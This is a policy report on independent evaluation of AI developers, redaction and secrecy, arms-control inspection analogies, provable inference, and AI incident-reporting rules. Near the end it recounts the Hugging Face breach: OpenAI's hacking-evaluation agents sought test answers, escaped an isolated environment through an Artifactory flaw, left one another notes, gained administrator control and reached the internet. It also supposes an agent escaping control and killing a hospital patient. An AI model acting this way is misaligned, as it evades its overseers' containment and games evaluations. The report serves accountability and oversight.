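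| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who chooses the scope | Largely METR, within that access | Apollo and OpenAI, who agreed on four questions | OpenAI, which also rules on requests for more |
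| Who publishes | METR | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within preset categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's scope at OpenAI falls between these. OpenAI selected the training run, and within it METR sets its own priorities.

On paper, METR has the best terms at Anthropic, which cannot veto its findings. But Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to one of the preset categories for redaction, so the categories limit its redactions only to the extent that it reads them narrowly. Three weeks later, METR also described a wider right to redact. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR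 had found most informative. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Apollo's account of the terms, under which OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform the company before any substantive discussion. An engineer worried about their own managers is therefore unlikely to raise the concern this way. According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack channels.

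The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is another serious limit, since a company may use such a model for months before the public sees it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. SecurityWeek describes the committee as a four-person panel with authority to halt releases, but the committee is part of the organisation.

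OpenAI can also delay publication. The principles it issued in September include time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when the finding is a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify when the finding is that the company skipped a test, because publishing that helps attackers little.

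Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list. The reply is fair but limited, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. But by 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too much for the pilot to answer its main questions (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

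### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Office can examine general-purpose AI models without the provider's consent. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to require documents and other information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Office chooses the scope, but must give the provider its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse.

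These powers apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. They cover the first three levels of access and potentially the model's internals. The Act does not give the Office a permanent presence inside the company, where its staff might notice problems they had not thought to ask about. The Office must also protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little from an investigation. It needs people who can interpret what it obtains, and METR is among the organizations that give it technical assistance.

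Government institutes usually test models by agreement with the developer. In August 2024, the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the American and British institutes, as well as to METR, Apollo and another private laboratory. Government testers may have classified knowledge about weapons that private groups lack, and they do not depend on the developer for money. But under these agreements they see only what the developer has consented to show, and joint testing by several governments also depends on that consent.

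California's law, SB 53, requires less access than the European law. A large developer can meet its duty to report on outside evaluators by stating that it used none. In a Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi et al. concluded that the state would have to strengthen its supply of evaluators to verify what companies disclose.

Governments outside the EU that have no institute of their own often have only the published reports to rely on. When Anthropic or OpenAI redacts something from a report, regulators in those countries therefore know less, even if no one intended to keep it from them.

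### Why developers set limits

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would expose trade secrets.

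Evaluators are also a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Attackers would have reason to try much harder against a group that held the secrets of several rival developers.

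METR limits what its own staff know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces the damage from a leak. But like the public, which has to take developers at their word, a developer has to rely on METR's own account of how well the system works.

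The evaluators mostly accept that companies will remove some evidence before publication, and ask for the right to describe what is missing. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This arrangement is good for readers because they can discount a conclusion if they know how much of its support is missing. Apollo's December statement about its narrowed pilot is an early example of why the right matters.

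Trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to restrict what evaluators publish than what they see. A vetted evaluator who reads internal messages on a company laptop reveals nothing to competitors unless they leak the contents, and the developer already accepts that risk with its own employees. Giving more people access does increase the risk, and it is reasonable to start with a short pilot. But neither point explains why an assessor should need OpenAI's involvement to hear an engineer's concerns.

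### Independence and the bank examiner

Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions cover an evaluator's interests, but independence also depends on whether the developer can pick the evaluators, end their access, edit their findings or sue them.

Money is the most visible problem. METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026),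 each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report could cost it other work as well as its contract with Anthropic.

Legal protection matters most to researchers who have no agreement with a developer. Serious testing requires attempts to bypass safeguards, which terms of use often forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have since agreed not to retaliate against independent evaluators of their most capable models, subject to conditions. Embedded evaluators instead have a contract that guarantees access but requires secrecy.

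Anthropic has compared METR's position with that of resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside the large banks they supervise. The comparison is apt for the desk and the daily contact with staff. Beyond that, American examiners have several powers that none of the embedded evaluators has:

- **Entry and tenure.** An examiner is there by law and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic can end METR's access, and OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire within months.
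- **Information.** An examiner of a national bank can look into all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. Transluce has to ask for anything beyond its agreed access, and OpenAI decides.
- **Selection.** The regulator assigns the examiner. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Consequences.** The agency behind the examiner can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. An evaluator can publish and advise.

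National banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees that the regulator sets. An evaluator can therefore remain independent while being paid by the company it examines, provided the company cannot choose the evaluator or stop paying after a bad report. Anthropic, however, can choose to pay Accenture rather than another evaluator, and can stop paying it after a bad report.

Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce can tell the public much of what they find, whereas bank examination reports are confidential. The evaluators add to transparency, while bank examiners are part of a system of accountability.

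Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially and too easy to dismiss to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR as an organisation would probably have to stand aside if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. Social ties are hard to avoid while so few people understand frontier models, and giving an overseer formal powers does not guarantee that it will be firm. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had seen weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Gyges's point about dismissal is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose, even if METR became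 larger and more distant from the company.

Only a legislature or a regulator can remove that dependence. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 ways for governments to fund such evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

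## When transparency conflicts with security

Developers tend to justify redactions by calling the information sensitive, and governments give a similar reason for keeping inspectors out of buildings. "Sensitive" can mean four different things, and how much secrecy is reasonable depends on which one applies.

Some information would help an attacker, such as the exact prompts that make a model write working malware. There is a strong case for withholding this information because attacks would harm strangers, but that case doesn't apply to the people who have to build defences against them.

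Other information would help a rival state or company build more capable AI, for example a training method that achieves the same result at half the cost. Disclosing it would reduce the developer's lead, and might also harm the public if it sped up a race that already leaves little time for safety work. This reason for secrecy weakens as rivals catch up.

Ordinary trade secrets, such as prices, customer contracts and product plans, have little to do with safety. The law protects them because their owners have a legitimate interest in keeping them secret, but regulators of banks and medicines routinely receive such information in confidence.

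The remaining reason for withholding information is embarrassment, which no one gives openly. A company can claim that an embarrassing fact is dangerous or commercially valuable, and outsiders can't disprove this without seeing the withheld passage. But they can ask how a hostile actor or competitor could use that kind of information.

### How much openness an agreement can bear

Rival states could often avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in.

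In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. An agreement has to be open enough that the state which might arm expects the other to catch it. But the inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring secret cheating is, in slightly shortened notation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

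Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. S is the value the agreement adds for the two sides combined, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ is a discount for waiting. The left side is what the cheater risks. The cheater loses the benefits of the agreement if the weapon appears, or if it doesn't but monitoring exposes the attempt. Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive.

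An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees its guards, its radar and the gaps in its defences. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out every agreement. Suppose a state gains 4 by cheating if inspectors miss it and loses 6 if they catch it. Its openness, t, ranges from 0 if it is closed to 1 if inspectors can go anywhere, and inspectors catch cheating with probability t. The average gain from cheating is then 4(1 − t) − 6t, or 4 − 10t, so the state no longer gains by cheating once t reaches 0.4. But inspectors also see other things, which reduces the state's security by 10t. The agreement is worth 3 to the state, so it will accept a t of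 no more than 0.3. No agreement is possible because deterring cheating requires a t of at least 0.4.

The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the illustrative example | Openness that deters cheating | Openness the inspected state accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 or more | 0.3 or less | No deal |
| Inspections expose half as much else (a loss of 5t) | 0.4 or more | 0.6 or less | Any t from 0.4 to 0.6 works |
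| Satellites add 0.2 to the chance of detection | 0.2 or more | 0.3 or less | Any t from 0.2 to 0.3 works |
| The agreement is worth 5 instead of 3 | 0.4 or more | 0.5 or less | Any t from 0.4 to 0.5 works |

Arms control between the world wars provides an example of each of the middle two rows. The great powers limited their battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and inspections would have exposed weaknesses in each country's defences.

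In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether departing missiles were of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The missile treaty is less clear evidence than it looks. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The leaders therefore lowered their estimate of how much inspections would harm security partly because they realised the military was citing security to avoid embarrassment. Political change may also matter in its own right. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*,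 Vaynman's later book traces some agreements to the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest.

An embarrassing fact can also be a security risk. In 1932, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, easily mistaken for civilian work or close to other secrets. AI development has several of these features. A data centre can train a dangerous model one month and serve ordinary customers the next, using the same chips, and it may also hold the developer's most valuable methods. States also want to keep the civilian benefits of a technology whose military uses they restrict. Vaynman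 and Volpe (2023) examine this dilemma across many technologies in *Dual Use Deception*. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and outsiders can partly track both.

### Inspections in Iraq and at chemical plants

For most of the 1990s, UN inspectors tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq hid most of the biological programme until a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected. It had suspended all three programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections.

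Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspections to Saddam's fear of a coup. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. To be thorough, inspectors had to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office protected him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

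The case fits the model well. It also shows that a promise of confidentiality gives little protection if a member government can use the inspectorate to spy. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This is more doubtful, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had more to protect than Saddam's life. Iraq also admitted new inspectors in late 2002, including to a presidential palace, and the United States still invaded the following March. Coe and Vaynman could reply that a few months of inspections under threat of invasion were no substitute for permanent ones.

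The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits what inspectors learn by accident. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that country. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it can insist on managed access. Under this arrangement, the two sides agree on limits that let inspectors confirm a fact without seeing unrelated secrets. The convention's verification annex allows the state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may also ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence of relevant chemicals. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way.

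Inspectors can also choose buildings at random instead of entering every one. If one of ten buildings holds a banned stock, a team that picks four has a 40% chance of finding it, while six buildings stay closed. Managed access can therefore ease the conflict in the model, because the state gives up fewer secrets for the same chance of detection.

Managed access has a better record of protecting secrets than of catching cheats. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, with similar protections for commercial information, and industry has continued to cooperate. But routine visits cover only sites that governments have declared. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even as inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's account of its weapons. The protections also did not satisfy everyone, since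 a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

Chemical inspectors know which molecules to look for and can set their instruments to report only matches with listed chemicals. Dangerous AI capabilities have no comparable signature, so negotiators would need to agree on a substitute that AI inspectors could measure, such as the amount of computation used in a training run.

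### When publishing helps defenders

Published findings are available to everyone, unlike secrets shown to an inspector under an agreement. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than those who want to prevent misuse. OpenAI had earlier delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay drew on the example of computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the vendor.

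Publishing a discovery adds little to an attacker's abilities if the attacker would have made it anyway or lacks the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", competent enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can be spread.

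Software flaws do well on most of these points. Attackers can often find the same flaw themselves, programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and updates then spread automatically. Other discoveries favour attackers. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the building, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no one can patch. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but does not help it defend against nuclear weapons.

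Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon do so anyway. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Their conclusion rests largely on the example of AI that imitates people, which was the main worry in 2020. If a model can break into computers, defenders can often patch the flaws it exploits, so they are better placed than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. Shevlane and Dafoe also did not weigh the other benefits of openness, though they note that outsiders need to see some of a laboratory's research to hold it accountable. Publication may therefore still be justified even when it would help attackers more than defenders.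 Because they consider only misuse, their analysis has little bearing on secrets whose release would mainly help a competitor.

### Mythos: defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

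Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis supports the general idea of giving defenders a head start. Defenders can use one most easily in software, because a supplier that fixes a flaw can protect all its customers at once. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's advantage lay mainly in exploiting flaws, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Because defenders mostly need to find flaws and attackers need to exploit them, the review gives a stronger reason to keep the model from attackers than to expect large benefits for defenders.

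The head start also lasted only two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Until then, a hospital outside the programme would have benefited only if Anthropic had chosen to give its software suppliers access.

### METR's report and a request from Parliament

METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research contains redactions. METR records that Anthropic described them as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a concern that has little to do with attackers. The situation is closer to the one Coe and Vaynman describe, because outsiders want to confirm a fact and the developer fears what else they would learn.

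Readers lost a lot through the redactions in this case. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. An expert's summary is often good enough when a measurement is clear, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and they cannot do so here because they cannot see it.

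The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, recognising the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

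Byrne has the better argument. Members of Parliament don't train models, and Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR. The company could reasonably ask who would read the copy, how the committee would store it and whether members would agree not to publish it, but White raised none of these points in the letter.

White's two reasons for the redactions also deserve different weight. If publishing the evidence would make rivals faster, it would undercut Anthropic's own call for companies to "pace the frontier", and the public has an interest in keeping the evidence secret. If publishing it would only cost Anthropic money, the public has much less reason to accept the redactions. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more, because the same redactions serve both.

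Avoiding embarrassment is a more plausible motive for the public wording of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which put the speed-up at less than a factor of two and omitted the doubts in the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

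The difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" would be of very little use to a competitor, so the vaguer wording seems to have no security or commercial justification. Still, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which makes "less than two" defensible. Anthropic also let METR publish the unflattering comparison instead of redacting it.

### The cryptography statement

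On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries.

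Withholding the methods is easy to justify. The companies report that federal post-quantum standards already provide a defence, because they rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. An organisation can switch to those standards without knowing how the attacks work, so publishing the methods would help almost no one but attackers.

Warning early also made sense. Switching is slow, and both companies had expected to need several years for their own systems before they moved the target to the first half of 2027. Two laboratories had found weaknesses independently, and the companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones. If others are likely to make the same discoveries, secrecy gives defenders limited time, and they can use it only if they know they should hurry.

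Whether to publish the names of the algorithms is a harder question. Publishing them would help a bank with thousands of systems to convert decide which to convert first, but it would also help a hostile intelligence service work out where to look. Involving a government was reasonable because the choice affects everyone who uses the internet, but only the American government had a say in what the public learned.

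Partial disclosure caused confusion. In a notice of 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, stated that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Bitcoin's owners had particular reason to worry because the companies had not said whether the kind of mathematics behind its signatures was affected.

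The omission of timelines is the hardest to justify. A rival might be able to infer from them which model made a discovery and how long it took. But outsiders would need the dates to check the companies' assurance that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

### Tiers, delays and checked redactions

A developer can give different audiences different amounts of detail. In the cryptography case, the United States briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The public still can't examine the evidence, but it doesn't have to rely only on the claims of two companies that sell AI.

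Each added audience increases the risk of a leak, and the inspections in Iraq showed that one untrustworthy member can compromise an international inspectorate. Companies can also warn one another in confidence, which helps them but not the public. The main weakness of tiered access is that the holder of the information usually decides who belongs in each tier. The United States briefed Britain, but countries without such a relationship had only the public statement. Anthropic placed METR in a higher tier than an elected committee, and no law required the company to explain why.

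Publishing all the evidence later is often better than publishing only part of it, because everyone can eventually check all of it. In computer security, researchers commonly give a vendor a few weeks to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The delay works because the danger mostly ends once users install the patch. But an attacker who has recorded encrypted messages for years could still read them after the sender switches to stronger encryption, so the companies may have reason to keep their methods secret well beyond 2027.

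A delay also needs an end date, because an indefinite delay amounts to a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for releasing their methods. There is a stronger case for setting a date for METR's redacted evidence, because material that would speed up competitors' work today will probably be of little use to them in a year or two. Neither METR's summary of the redactions nor White's letter mentions releasing the evidence later.

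An independent evaluator can also read the full text and tell the public whether the redactions are fair. METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. In its November 2026 report, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outside review makes it harder for a company to withhold an embarrassing fact by claiming security, since someone outside the company has seen it.

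But an evaluator may be unable to describe a redaction without revealing what it hides, and METR reported that some of the November redactions were of this kind. Evidence that a company leaves out is also harder to notice than a passage it blacks out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, the company did not ask it to comment on specific redactions, although the report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An evaluator can object to a redaction, but reversing it would take a regulator or court with the power to order disclosure.

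### Proving a fact without revealing the data

The missile-factory sensor and the chemical inspectors' instruments let inspectors check one thing while keeping other information hidden. Researchers are trying to do the same for AI with cryptography, so that a developer could prove a statement about a model without showing it to anyone.

The most advanced example with a public prototype is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside cryptographers and released in November 2026. It uses a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, which a verifier can check without seeing the secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. When the model answers a question, the developer produces a proof that the committed model generated that answer. The proof fails if someone has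 secretly substituted a cheaper or altered model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For example, a regulator could confirm that the model serving the public is the one that evaluators tested. The tool is still far from routine use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, too much for a company to prove every answer. Proving a random sample of one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7 to 10% to the cost of running the model, but the developer would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

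Even a proof that was easy to produce could show a regulator or rival state only which model gave an answer, not whether that model is safe or whether the developer is training a more dangerous one elsewhere. The proof is also only as sound as the cryptography behind it, and the December statement leaves outsiders unsure which algorithms have weaknesses.

An agreement between states to limit AI development would need a way to verify training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². The proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Anyone with more computing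 power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would first establish whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

Ideally, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would settle that question without exposing anything else. Scher and colleagues say the coalition would still have to develop these mechanisms, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. At first, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to the chips. Each government would have to admit its rival's inspectors, or ones its rival trusts, to the data centres that hold its most valuable models. Coe and Vaynman found that states are most reluctant to grant this kind of access.

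## Reporting serious AI incidents to authorities

Inspections and published frameworks help outsiders judge how a developer works in general. Incident reporting means telling an authority about a specific event after something goes wrong, usually within a deadline, so that the authority can act in time. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added rules, and those of New York and Illinois will take effect at the start of 2027.

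### From detection to lessons

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as ways the company might learn of an incident. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and whether any law requires a report. If one does, the company collects the relevant facts from its investigation and sends them to the authority.

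A company usually decides on its own how to classify an event. If staff record it as a software outage, they will not see a reporting deadline to meet, and the authority will not know there was a classification to question.

The EU's Code of Practice divides reporting into stages because the first notice is often due before anyone understands the cause. A signatory sends an initial report with the basic facts, sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The authority can investigate in the meantime. The last step is to share the lessons with other developers and the public, but the rules contain much less about this than about deadlines.

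### What the rules cover

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident by listing kinds of harm (reproduced in DLA Piper, 2025). The voluntary Code of Practice sets a deadline for each kind and adds cybersecurity breaches to the list.

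| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Essentially the same as California |
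| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | As under the Act | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
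| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | As under the Act | Exempt from the public records law; the state may pass reports to its legislature, its governor and the federal government | Framework modelled on California's |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than New York's 72-hour deadline, which applies only to events that meet the definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, compared the American state laws for the Center for European Policy Analysis and found that none of the cases so far in which AI agents broke into outside systems had clearly met the definition those laws share.

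### One event, several countries

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent built in California escapes its developer's control and shuts down equipment at a Belgian hospital, and a patient dies. The developer would probably have to report the incident to New York within 72 hours, to the EU's AI Office within ten days and to California within 15 days, using a different form for each. Anyone who later added up the authorities' totals could count one death three times, or miss a less serious event that qualifies as an incident under EU rules but not under California's.

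The OECD has tried to make incident reports comparable. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of rights. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's 2025 paper *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* lists 29 items that a report can contain, including the date, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the system involved and its task. Only a few items are compulsory in a report that follows the framework, and countries can adapt the rest to their own laws. The framework is voluntary and does not oblige anyone to report.

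In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) said it would align EU incident monitoring with the OECD framework wherever possible. But that guidance concerns Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and doesn't cover general-purpose models. Contributors to Tech Policy Press objected that the draft assumed one system failing once, whereas some of the worst risks come from interactions between systems. The OECD's definition could cover such interactions.

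A shared format would let two authorities recognise reports of the same event, even if their reporting thresholds differed. Shared thresholds would be harder to agree on, but without them an authority that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer applied a narrower definition of a serious incident.

### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of these rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and with some safeguards switched off. The agents looked for answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Artifactory is the software library from which the agents could install approved programs.

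| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew, or whom OpenAI told |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Agents try to reach the internet and start leaving one another notes in Artifactory | No recorded notice by staff |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team sees both the notes and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
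| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Incident responders; the next day OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes Artifactory |
| 7 and 8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again | No recorded notice by staff |
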